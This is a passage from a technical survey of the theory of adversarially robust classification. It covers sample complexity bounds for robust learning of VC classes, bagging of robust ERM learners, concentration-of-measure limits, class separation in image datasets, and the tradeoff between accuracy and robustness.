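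The VC dimension of this class is at most 1. Getting all four labellings of two inputs would require one classifier that outputs −1 on both and another that outputs −1 on only one of them, but at most one classifier outputs −1 on any given input. If every x_i has the correct label +1, the ball around x_i contains an error of h_b exactly when the i-th bit of b is 1. So for every subset of the m balls, some classifier has errors in exactly those balls. Hence v_ε is at least m, and m can be as large as we like.

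A large v_ε rules out only one method of proof. To show that learning itself fails, Montasser and colleagues fix a sample size n, use 3n points, and keep only the classifiers with exactly n ones in their bit string, so each has an error in exactly n of the 3n balls. The data distribution is uniform on 2n of the points, chosen at random and unknown to the learner, and every label is +1. One classifier in the class has all its errors around the other n points, so its robust risk is zero.

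The learner sees at most n of the 2n points. It must output a classifier with n bad balls, and it can keep those balls away from the points it has seen, as robust ERM does. But it cannot tell from the data which unseen points belong to the distribution, and at least half of them do. On average, then, at least n/2 of the bad balls fall on points in the distribution, so the average robust risk is at least 1/4. Therefore, for some choice of the 2n points, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

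A learner with more than n examples could still succeed on this class. The proof therefore builds a separate copy for every n, places the copies far apart, and has each classifier output −1 at the central points of every copy but its own. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner to learn it robustly. ERM easily learns the same class in the ordinary sense.

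The balls in this proof are standard metric balls of a fixed radius in ordinary d-dimensional space, but the class of classifiers is artificial. Montasser and colleagues tailor it to the balls by hiding the errors inside them. Ashtiani and colleagues show that the result does not depend on the exact radius. In their version, the exceptional points of h_b form a sequence that converges on x_i, at distances ε/p, ε/p², ε/p³ and so on, with a different prime p for each classifier so that no two sequences meet. Every bad ball then contains an error at any radius above zero. The construction works on a line and carries over to any higher dimension.

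The proof needs balls with many points, because each ball must supply a different exceptional point to half of the 2^m classifiers. A ball of k points therefore limits m to about log₂ k. With finite balls, proper learning is no longer impossible but can require more examples, and Montasser and colleagues note that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k. They leave open whether any realistic class of neural networks behaves like this, so the theorem shows that robust ERM can fail but does not explain any particular network's failures.

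### How a vote gets round the obstacle

In the 3n-point class, the classifier that always answers +1 has zero robust risk, but it is not a member. Each member errs in n balls, though no two members err at the same input, so a majority vote of any three different members always answers +1. An improper learner may output such a vote.

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every class with a finite VC dimension has an improper learner that learns it robustly, whatever the perturbation sets. In the realisable case, their learner runs robust ERM on every subset of roughly v training examples, which gives a large but finite pool of classifiers. It then collects all the points in all the training balls and keeps one representative for each pattern of the pool's answers. Boosting picks classifiers from the pool one at a time, giving more weight to the representatives that earlier picks got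 wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the picks are right on any given representative, and therefore on any given point in the training balls, so their majority vote has an empirical robust risk of zero.

That says nothing yet about fresh examples. For those, the proof uses the fact that a small part of the data determines the final vote. A random selection of the picks is enough to preserve the majority, and the number needed is of the order of the dual VC dimension v*. This is the VC dimension with inputs and classifiers exchanged: the largest number of classifiers in H that inputs can split in every possible way. Each pick depends on about v examples, so about v·v* examples determine the vote. The rest act much like a test set, and if the vote is right throughout all their balls it is probably right throughout most fresh ones. The number of examples needed is of order

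(v·v*/α) · log(v·v*/α) + log(1/δ)/α.

For linear classifiers v* is proportional to v, but in general the only limit is v* < 2^(v+1), and some classes reach it. With v = 10, v* can be 2,047, which makes the product v·v* 20,470. The learner also calls robust ERM about n^v times. Montasser and colleagues did not claim that the learner was practical, and they asked whether the exponential dependence on v was necessary.

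### Bagging robust ERMs

It is not necessary. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaces the whole apparatus with bagging, a standard method that trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote. Each resample starts from the first t training examples, with t chosen at random between n/4 and n − 1, and draws t examples from these with replacement. The learner runs robust ERM on each resample and outputs the majority vote. In the realisable case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most

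C · (v + log(1/δ)) / n.

To see why a vote helps where a single robust ERM does not, suppose that someone picks one point φ(x) in every ball before seeing any data. Errors at these points behave like ordinary errors of a class with VC dimension at most v. Robust ERM makes none of them on its training examples, so ordinary theory guarantees that it makes few on fresh examples. This does not cover all the errors of a single robust ERM, because their location depends on the training sample and no φ chosen in advance will match it. But a vote is wrong at a point only if at least half of the classifiers, trained on different samples, are wrong at that same point. The location then depends on the whole distribution of robust ERMs rather than on one sample, so φ can be chosen in advance.

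Montasser makes this precise as follows. For a fresh example (x, y), let a(x, y) be the largest share of robust ERMs, over all possible training samples, that get the same point in the ball around x wrong. Then for any θ between 0 and 1,

P[ a(x, y) ≥ θ ] ≤ (c/θ²) · v/n.

Finding the worst point for each robust ERM and then averaging over samples can give a result that stays above a constant for every n, as the class with 3n points shows. The result goes to zero if one instead averages over samples at each point and then finds the worst point.

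The number of resamples needed is of order v* + log(1/δ), so the dual VC dimension still affects the amount of computation. Montasser proves that this dependence is unavoidable for a learner that can access the class only by calling robust ERM. For every v, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most v* − 1 calls fails for some distribution, however many training examples it has. On that distribution, its robust risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

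The lower bound works by hiding a pair of inputs from the learner. If the learner makes fewer than v* calls, then whatever classifiers they return, the construction contains two inputs that each returned classifier labels the same way. The right classifier, which the calls have almost certainly not returned, labels one of the two +1 and the other −1. The learner has almost no evidence about which is which, so it has to guess and is wrong about half the time. Here Montasser tailors both the perturbation sets and the class, so the result leaves open whether norm balls ever require so many calls. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three ERMs is already optimal.

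### Why at most 60v examples go wrong

A few weeks later, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, gave a short, independent proof of the same bound for the realisable case. It uses a slightly different vote, which they call binomial bagging. This method runs robust ERM on each of the 2^n subsets of the training set and takes the majority answer at each input. We write h_A for the classifier that robust ERM returns on the subset A.

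Suppose that some member of H is right throughout the balls around all n training examples. For each i, we remove example i, form the vote from the other n − 1 examples, and check whether this vote makes an error anywhere in the ball around x_i. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails. We claim that q ≤ 60v, regardless of n. For each of the q failures, we fix one point z_i in the ball around x_i at which the vote without example i is wrong.

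The proof first finds a lower bound on how often the classifiers h_A are wrong at these points. Half of the 2^n subsets leave out example i. Their classifiers are the ones that vote when i is left out, and at least half of them must be wrong at z_i. So at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong at z_i. This holds for each of the q points, so averaged over all subsets, h_A is wrong at q/4 or more of them.

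An average of q/4 means that a fair share of the subsets must have many errors. Let g be the share whose classifier is wrong at q/5 or more of the points. These have at most q errors each and the others have fewer than q/5, so

q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5,

which gives g ≥ 1/16.

We now turn to the upper limit. Each h_A produces a pattern of right and wrong answers at the q points. By Sauer's lemma, the members of H can produce at most M = (eq/v)^v different patterns when q ≥ v. Because at least 2^n/16 subsets produce a pattern with at least q/5 errors, some such pattern must come from at least 2^n/(16M) subsets.

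But robust ERM is right throughout the ball of every example it trains on. If h_A is wrong at z_i, then A cannot contain example i. All the subsets that produce the chosen pattern must therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

2^n/(16M) ≤ 2^(n − q/5), or equivalently 2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality must fail once q is large enough. At q = 60v, the left side is 4,096^v and the right side is about 16 · 163^v. Even when v = 1, the left side is larger, at 4,096 against about 2,610, which contradicts the inequality. The difference only increases for larger q, so q must be less than 60v.

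This count does not depend on the size or shape of the balls. The proof uses one point from each ball, and H has the same limited number of patterns on a fixed list of points whether or not robustness is the objective. The balls add the requirement that training on an example must make the classifier right at z_i, and robust ERM meets this requirement.

This gives a bound on the robust risk because the n training examples and the fresh example are together n + 1 draws from D, and each draw is equally likely to be the fresh one. The expected robust risk of a vote trained on n examples is therefore at most 60v/(n + 1). With v = 10, about 60,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri form a separate vote from the first t examples for each t from n/4 to n − 1, and take a majority vote of these votes. If the final classifier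 is wrong somewhere in a ball, at least half of the separate votes are wrong at the same point, so the final classifier's robust risk is at most twice their average robust risk.

The agnostic case takes more work, since even the best member of H may be wrong in some training balls and robust ERM no longer guarantees a right answer on the examples it has seen. A cut-off at half the votes is then too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of votes as a score, average it over prefixes of the data, and choose the cut-off on examples that they have held back. With probability at least 1 − δ,

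R_ε(ĥ) ≤ R*_ε + C · ( √(R*_ε · B) + B ), where B = (v + log(1/δ)) / n.

If R*_ε is zero the square root disappears and the error falls as 1/n, as in the realisable case.

The table compares the numbers of examples, leaving out constants and the terms in log(1/δ). The last column is for the realisable case.

| Learner | Examples, realisable | Examples, agnostic | Calls to robust ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
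| Best ordinary learner (ε = 0) | v/α | v/α² | none |
| Montasser and colleagues | v·v*/α, with log factors | v·v*/α², with log factors | about n^v |
| Montasser | v/α | v/α², with log factors | about v* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri | v/α | v/α² | about 2^n, or v* + log n per prefix with random subsets |

As guarantees for all perturbation sets, the entries v/α and v/α² cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Ordinary learning is the case in which each ball contains only its centre, so the lower bounds for ordinary learning apply. Robust learning can be much easier for particular balls. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case in which H contains every possible function and the adversary can move any input anywhere. The VC dimension is infinite, but only the two constant classifiers are worth considering, and one training example is enough to choose between them.

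Hanneke and Shaeiri also show that a proper learner is enough for classes H that satisfy the following condition for some number k. For any finite collection of members of H, there is another member that agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a share 1/k of them differ from it. A proper learner can then replace the majority vote with that single member, using on the order of (k·v·log k + log(1/δ))/α examples. No single k works for the 3n-point classes at every n, because at most one member labels any given input −1, but no member labels every input +1.

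### What the bounds leave open

Hanneke and Shaeiri summarise their result by saying that robustness "incurs no additional distribution-free statistical cost". This summary is accurate but easy to misread. The realisable case now has two independent proofs.

The learners vote over robust ERMs rather than ordinary ones. An ordinary ERM is right only at the centres of the training balls, so the step in the counting proof that forces a subset to leave out example i fails. Voting removes errors that differ between classifiers, but in the tiled cube every classifier h_s with s > 0 is wrong at the same cell centres, so any vote among them is wrong there too.

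The theorems also assume that the learner can perform robust ERM, and count only how often it does so. This is reasonable for a linear classifier in the realisable case, since the conditions y(w·x + b) ≥ ε‖w‖₁ + 1 over all the training examples form a linear programme, which is efficiently solvable. For general classes it is a strong assumption, because robust ERM with ε = 0 is the problem of minimising ordinary training errors, which is already intractable in general. Montasser therefore states his computational result conditionally, saying that efficient robust learning is possible in the realisable case if an efficient algorithm for robust ERM exists.

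If adversarial training replaces robust ERM, the search can miss an error, and a classifier can then be wrong at z_i even though it trained on example i, a case the counting proof rules out. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying votes over adversarially trained models to try to reduce robust overfitting, in which longer adversarial training increases the robust risk on fresh examples. They report no experiments on this.

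The guarantee is relative to R*_ε, the robust risk of the most robust member of H. If that risk is 40%, the bound is 40% plus α. A richer class may contain a more robust member but has a larger v. Sometimes no class helps, as in Kim and Kwon's example with three points.

The bound is also too large to be useful for large networks. If v is a million, 60v/(n + 1) reaches 1% only with six billion examples. Ordinary VC bounds have the same weakness, so comparing the two is little help in estimating how many examples a network needs in practice. Both also describe the worst distribution for a given class. For a particular distribution, robust and ordinary learning can need very different numbers of examples. With certain Gaussian data, robust learning takes far more examples than ordinary learning, but no more than the worst-case bounds for ordinary learning allow.

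### Two weaker requirements

Before the 2026 results, the exponential bound led researchers to look for an easier version of the problem. One version allows some tolerance in the radius. The learner must still be robust at radius ε, but its robust risk is compared with the best that a member of H achieves at the larger radius (1 + γ)ε. When γ is small, a user would seldom care about the difference.

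Ashtiani and colleagues show that a simple two-step learner works in this setting. It runs robust ERM once at the larger radius, then answers each query z with the resulting classifier's majority label within distance γε of z. This smoothing removes isolated errors like those in the class with 3n points. In general, if the smoothed answer is wrong at some z within ε of x, the original classifier must be wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball fills a fixed share, (γ/(1 + γ))^d, of the larger ball around x. An error region of at least a fixed volume must contain a point from a suitably chosen finite test set, so the analysis reduces to finite perturbation sets, where uniform convergence works.

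In the realisable case, with Euclidean balls, this takes a number of examples of order

( v · (log v + d · log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ) ) / α,

up to further logarithmic factors. For d = 3,072 and γ = 0.1 the term d · log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400, and the new bounds for bagging remove it without needing any tolerance. Tolerance therefore no longer saves examples in the worst case, but it does save computation: one call to robust ERM replaces a vote that may need exponentially many in v. It does not rescue proper learning, which still fails for classes of VC dimension 1, as the converging sequences show. The smoothing step is what takes the learner outside H, and Ashtiani and colleagues call the result "almost proper".

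The other option is to tolerate errors in a small fraction of each ball. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats this as probabilistic robustness, a compromise between average-case and worst-case performance. It is also easy to test. If a classifier is right at 460 random points in a ball, we can be 99% confident that it is wrong on at most 1% of that ball, though no number of random points can rule out errors entirely.

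However, an adversary may need only the 1% error that this requirement permits. The tiled-cube classifier with s = 0.9 and d = 100 easily meets the requirement, even though every ball contains an error.

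## Proofs for particular data distributions: geometry, sample size and accuracy

The distribution-free theorems hold for every data distribution, so they describe the worst case. A theorem about a single, fully specified distribution can be much sharper. It can give the distance from a typical example to the nearest error, or the number of examples needed to train a robust classifier. But it applies only to data that fit the model, and photographs fit none of the models below exactly.

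### Why a small error region is close to most points

In the tiled cube, every example was close to an error because the errors lay evenly across the cube. For some distributions the arrangement hardly matters. Suppose that the d coordinates of x are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write Φ(t) for the probability that one such draw is below t. If the error region E has mass R, then

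P[ x lies within ℓ2 distance ε of E ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(R) + ε ).

This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) credits it to Christer Borell. Equality holds when E is a half-space, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. If E contains the points whose first coordinate is above t, widening it by ε lowers the threshold to t − ε and raises its mass from Φ(−t) to Φ(−t + ε). Every other region of the same mass grows at least as much.

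For a classifier that errs on 1% of points, Φ⁻¹(R) is −2.33, so at least 50% of all points lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. With d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, a typical point has a norm of about √3,072, or 55. A change of about 4% of that norm can therefore move at least half of all points to an error, wherever the errors are. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

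Lowering the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. At one error in a million, half of all points are still within 4.75 of an error, which is about twice the distance at an error rate of 1%.

The inequality is much less informative for the ℓ∞ norm. If the errors are the points whose first coordinate is above 2.33, an adversary who may change every coordinate by 0.042 can reach an error from only about 1.1% of points. If the errors are instead the points whose coordinates sum to more than 2.33√d, the region also has a mass of 1%, but the same adversary can reach it from half of all points, because the shifts in all 3,072 coordinates add up.

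A robust classifier is still possible. If the model makes no errors, E is empty and so is its expansion. But a model with a standard risk of 1% cannot have a robust accuracy above 1% at an ℓ2 radius of 4.65.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this link on data for which they knew the correct labels. Half of the examples lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and each point's label is the sphere it lies on. They prove that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction R of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order |Φ⁻¹(R)|/√d. This average distance is largest when all the errors lie in one cap, the part of the sphere that a flat cut removes. In high dimensions,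 even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. With d = 500 and R = 1%, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10.

They then trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that moved points only along the sphere, which kept their true label the same, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in 10 million, the formula gives 0.23 as the largest possible average distance, only slightly more than the attack found. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 more networks of three designs, and wherever they could estimate the error rate, the distances were again close to the theoretical maximum.

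Yet the task has an easy robust solution. A rule that checks whether the norm of x exceeds 1.15 makes no errors and withstands every ℓ2 change smaller than 0.15. A network with one hidden layer and squared activations can represent such a rule. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of x, and it is perfect exactly when every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After 50 million examples all 500 coefficients were in that range. After training on only one million they mostly were not, although this network too made no errors on 20 million test points. On a typical point the sum averages over 500 terms, and coefficients that are too large cancel out those that are too small. An attacker can move the point towards the directions with the wrong coefficients, where nothing cancels.

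Gilmer and colleagues also started this network at a perfect solution and kept training it. Within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again, even though the average loss on test data kept falling, because that average can fall while some coefficients move out of range.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, note that the spheres have only one degree of freedom, since only the norm matters. They suspect that the difficulty came from the type of network rather than a lack of information in the data. The squared network's success supports this, although it too needed more than a million examples.

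### Limits that apply even to a perfect classifier

The isoperimetric inequality can also limit the robustness of classifiers that make no errors. If a classifier outputs +1 on half of the Gaussian distribution and −1 on the other half, expanding either half by 2.33 in every direction covers at least 99% of the mass. So at most 1% of points are classified +1 and lie further than 2.33 from any point classified −1, and the same holds with the labels swapped. At least 98% of points are therefore within 2.33 of a point that is classified differently. If the classifier is perfect, this is because the true label also changes within that distance.

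Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, bring this kind of argument closer to images by assuming a smooth generative model, a function g that turns a random vector z into an image g(z). If z is Gaussian and g never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, then two vectors 2.33 apart produce images at most 2.33L apart. If a classifier assigns half the images to each of two classes, at least 98% of the images must then lie within 2.33L of an image it assigns to the other class. Whether 2.33L is a small change to an image depends on g. The paper derives limits of this kind for every classifier, and also proves that some perturbations fool several accurate classifiers at once.

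*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) studies data on a sphere and in the unit cube, which contains every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The cube theorem requires that no class be too concentrated. Real photographs may well violate this condition, because almost every point in the cube looks like static. The theorem is also uninformative in high dimensions for ℓ∞ perturbations with ε below 1, and at ε = 1 an adversary could turn any image into any other.

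*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises related results by Mahloujifar and colleagues, who proved that if a sphere, a ball or a cube is divided into a few regions of non-negligible size, most points lie close to a region other than their own. Ford and colleagues place this work in the same line of research as a "no free lunch" theorem by Elvis Dohmatob, and remark that such proofs typically concern toy distributions because they require knowing the distribution exactly.

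Schmidt and colleagues object that the limits proved by Fawzi and colleagues also apply to human vision, as Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge. Adversarial images typically fool a network without changing people's judgement, and a limit that applies to both cannot explain this difference. This seems a strong objection to using the theorems to explain present failures, though they remain valid upper limits for data that meet their assumptions.

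### Noisy copies of a real image

In one case the Gaussian assumption is true by construction. If someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a real image x₀, the noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution around x₀, whatever the distribution of images may be. Ford and colleagues use this to apply the inequality to real networks. If a model errs on a share R of the noisy copies, with R below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

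σ · |Φ⁻¹(R)|.

With R = 1% and σ = 0.1, this limit is 0.23. The noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, more than twenty times as far. Ford and colleagues estimated the distance to the nearest error for five models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found distances close to the limit. They conclude that errors this close are unsurprising, given how often the models fail under noise.

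The theorem covers the noisy copies, not x₀ itself. For a clean image, Ford and colleagues compare the model with a linear one, whose nearest error lies exactly σ · |Φ⁻¹(R)| from x₀. For most test images, the distance to the nearest error was close to that prediction. One exception was a photograph of a panda, for which the linear model predicted an error of one particular class at a distance of 0.246 and an attack found one at 0.189. When any class was allowed, the attack found an error at 0.024.

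### How far apart real classes are

The robust risk can be zero only if a gap of at least 2ε separates the classes (see the section on low average error). In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this gap in four image datasets by computing the ℓ∞ distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image of another class.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by 2ε |
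|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The figure for SVHN excludes three of the 73,257 training images, which were either duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet classes, had three such duplicate pairs and two very noisy images.

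Yang and colleagues then prove that separation is sufficient. Suppose that any two points of opposite classes are at least 2r apart, let X₊ and X₋ be the sets of all possible positive and negative inputs, and define the score

f(x) = [ distance from x to X₋ − distance from x to X₊ ] / 2r.

At a positive input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the margin is at least 1. The same holds at negative inputs. Neither distance can change by more than the input moves, so f has a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. The margin condition from the section on low average error then implies that the sign of f has perfect accuracy and perfect robustness at every ε below r.

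At the usual radii, the measured distances give no reason to think robustness is impossible on these datasets. Yang and colleagues add that earlier optimal-transport estimates also showed no unavoidable robust error there. The theorem requires separation between all the images the distribution can produce, however, and the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that any closer pairs must be rare enough not to have turned up in the test sets.

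The training images alone do not determine the classifier f, because f uses the distance to every possible member of each class. Replacing X₊ and X₋ with the training images gives a nearest-neighbour rule, which can be inaccurate even when the classes are separated. A new picture of a dog must be some distance from every picture of a cat, but it can still be closer to a cat in the training set than to any dog in it.

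Separation also does not determine which label people would give to images between the classes. The user studies mentioned in the first section suggest that a change of 0.1 can alter what people see in a CIFAR-10 image, even though balls of that radius around images from different classes do not overlap in the data. The separation result is consistent with the theorem about the concentric spheres, which are also separated, by 0.3. A perfect classifier exists for the spheres too, but a classifier that errs on 1% of the inner sphere still has errors close to most points on it.

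### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues work out how much data it takes to find a robust classifier, if one exists, for two Gaussian classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The unknown vector θ has norm √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. σ may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), which makes any single coordinate nearly useless for predicting y.

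A learner can nonetheless get 99% accuracy from one example (x, y). It sets w = yx and classifies each fresh input x′ by the sign of w·x′. This score contains a term of size ‖θ‖² = d with the correct label's sign, while the dot product of the two noise vectors has a typical size of only σ²√d. If σ² is a small enough multiple of √d, the first term outweighs the noise.

The adversary can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, a sum of absolute values in which noise from different coordinates does not cancel. With d = 3,072, σ = 4 and each entry of θ equal to +1 or −1, one coordinate alone predicts the label with about 60% accuracy. The sum of absolute weights is about 3,072 for the ideal classifier w = θ, but about 10,100 for the one-example classifier. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the adversary can therefore shift the one-example classifier's score by about 5,050, while a typical correct score is about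 3,070. Averaging yx over more examples reduces the noise in w. Normal approximations give the following accuracies.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | about 2% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | about 74% |
| 8 | nearly 100% | about 99% |

These three classifiers have almost the same clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the averaging learner has a robust risk of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For smaller ε, one example is enough.

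They also prove that no other method can do much better. If θ is a random Gaussian vector and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learner has an expected robust risk of almost one half, which is about the same as that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

In the proof, the learner's remaining uncertainty about θ after n training examples is Gaussian. To the learner, a new positive example therefore follows a Gaussian distribution centred on a vector m, which the training data determine, and a new negative example follows the same distribution centred on −m. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every positive example and add m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

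Each coordinate of m has a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), which is small when there are few examples and much noise. The largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times this standard deviation. For it to be at most ε, n can be at most roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d). With σ² proportional to √d, this is the bound in the theorem.

The adversary in this proof uses one vector m for every example, without inspecting the classifier, and the same m defeats every learner trained on those data. This is a simple model of transfer, in which a perturbation made for one network also fools others.

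The required sample size grows with d, but the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log d. At d = 3,072, √d is 55 and ln d is 8, so the theorem establishes how the requirement grows but does not give a usable count for an image dataset. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, finds a similar gap between ordinary and robust prediction for ℓ2 perturbations. The models are simplified transformers that learn each new task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their parameters. To come within the same fixed distance of the best achievable error, ordinary prediction needs one such example and robust prediction needs on the order of √d.

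### When thresholding removes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues change only the kind of feature to show that this gap depends on the data. In their second model, every coordinate of x is +1 or −1. An unknown vector θ, also with ±1 entries, is the typical pattern for the positive class, and −θ is the typical pattern for the negative class. Each coordinate of x matches its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy.

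Linear classifiers still need far more data to be robust. At radii comparable to τ, they again require on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and above 3τ no linear classifier has a small robust risk, however much data it is trained on. A classifier can avoid this problem by replacing every coordinate with its sign before applying the rule learned from one example. Each original value is +1 or −1, so a change smaller than 1 cannot alter its sign, and taking signs recovers the original input. One example is therefore enough for robustness at every ε below 1.

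MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so the binary model resembles MNIST more closely than it does colour photographs. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, a thresholding layer helped on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other images.

### Why this agrees with the distribution-free bounds

In the worst case, robust learning needs only a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, but in the Gaussian model the ratio grows with √d. For linear classifiers, both kinds of learning need a number of examples proportional to d in the worst case, while the much easier Gaussian model requires only one example for accuracy and at most order √d for robustness.

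For an easy distribution, the distribution-free theorems don't limit the ratio of the examples needed for robustness to those needed for accuracy. With d = 3,072 and an error of 1%, the worst-case requirement is a constant times 300,000 examples. A distribution that needs one example for accuracy could need hundreds for robustness and still be far below that figure.

### A reliable feature and many fragile ones

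In the models of Schmidt and colleagues, enough data gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution on which no amount of data gives such a classifier.

The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is about 3/√d. Each of these predicts y only weakly, but their average has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean is about three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore gives the right label about 99.9% of the time.

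An adversary who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η can shift each weak feature of a positive example down by 2η. The weak features then have exactly the same distribution as in a negative example. For d = 3,072, this shift is only about 0.11 per feature, which is far too small to make the reliable feature look like it came from a negative example.

Suppose that p is 95%. After the attack, 95% of positive examples combine a reliable feature of +1 with weak features typical of a negative. Some genuine negatives have the same combination, namely the 5% whose reliable feature is wrong, and no classifier can tell the two groups apart. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy errs on 1% of examples, so it can get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong. It therefore answers +1 on at most a fifth of such inputs, and is right on at most a fifth of the attacked positives in this group. A fifth of 95%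 is 19%. (Spending the permitted errors on other combinations would help less.)

The general bound is

robust accuracy ≤ (p/(1 − p)) · R(h).

When p = 95%, a classifier with 96% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature achieves 95% on both measures.

Tsipras and colleagues also compare the two training objectives on this distribution, using a support vector machine, for η at least 4/√d and p at most 97.5%. Minimising the average loss over the whole distribution gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when ε is at least 2η. Minimising the average worst-case loss gives standard and robust accuracy of p for any ε below 1. Since both objectives use the true distribution, a shortage of examples cannot explain the difference. Minimising the average loss gives weight to any feature that carries some information,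 including features that an adversary can reverse.

Kumano's Gaussian model shows the same conflict when the features differ in variance. Let μ be the mean of the positive class and Σ the covariance matrix. The most accurate linear weights are Σ⁻¹μ, which give most weight to features with little noise. The best robust weights under the ℓ2 norm are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with ε. Adding τ to every variance reduces the advantage of a quiet feature. No classifier of any kind has a lower robust risk.

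For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.001. The weights that maximise clean accuracy are in the ratio 1 to 100, and give 99.95% clean accuracy but essentially no robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The best robust weights are in a ratio of about 5 to 1, and give 85% clean and 70% robust accuracy. This difference remains even with infinite data. When all variances are equal, however, both formulas give weights in the same direction, so clean and robust accuracy don't conflict.

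Yang and colleagues reply that the construction of Tsipras and colleagues works only if the classes are not separated. A Gaussian has unlimited range, so positive and negative examples can be arbitrarily close, and the radius in the bound is at least the full distance between the class means in each weak feature. In the four image datasets, by contrast, ε is less than half the distance between the classes. The attack used by Tsipras and colleagues also changes which label is more probable, so it would not count as adversarial under the stricter definition of Suggala and colleagues.

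Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a task for which no classifier is both highly accurate and robust. They argue that even when such a classifier exists, networks may rely on fragile features, and robust training would then lower their accuracy. Their theorem does not prove this for images, but the separation measurements do not refute it either, because those measurements concern which classifiers exist, not which ones training finds.

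### The same best model, but too few examples

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when the best model is perfectly robust. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a one-dimensional regression problem scored by squared error.

Nearly all inputs are whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the correct output is the input plus some noise. A few inputs lie a small distance ε to either side of a whole number and have the same correct output as that number. The true function is therefore a staircase, flat around each whole number. It is the most accurate predictor, and perturbations of size ε do not change its output.

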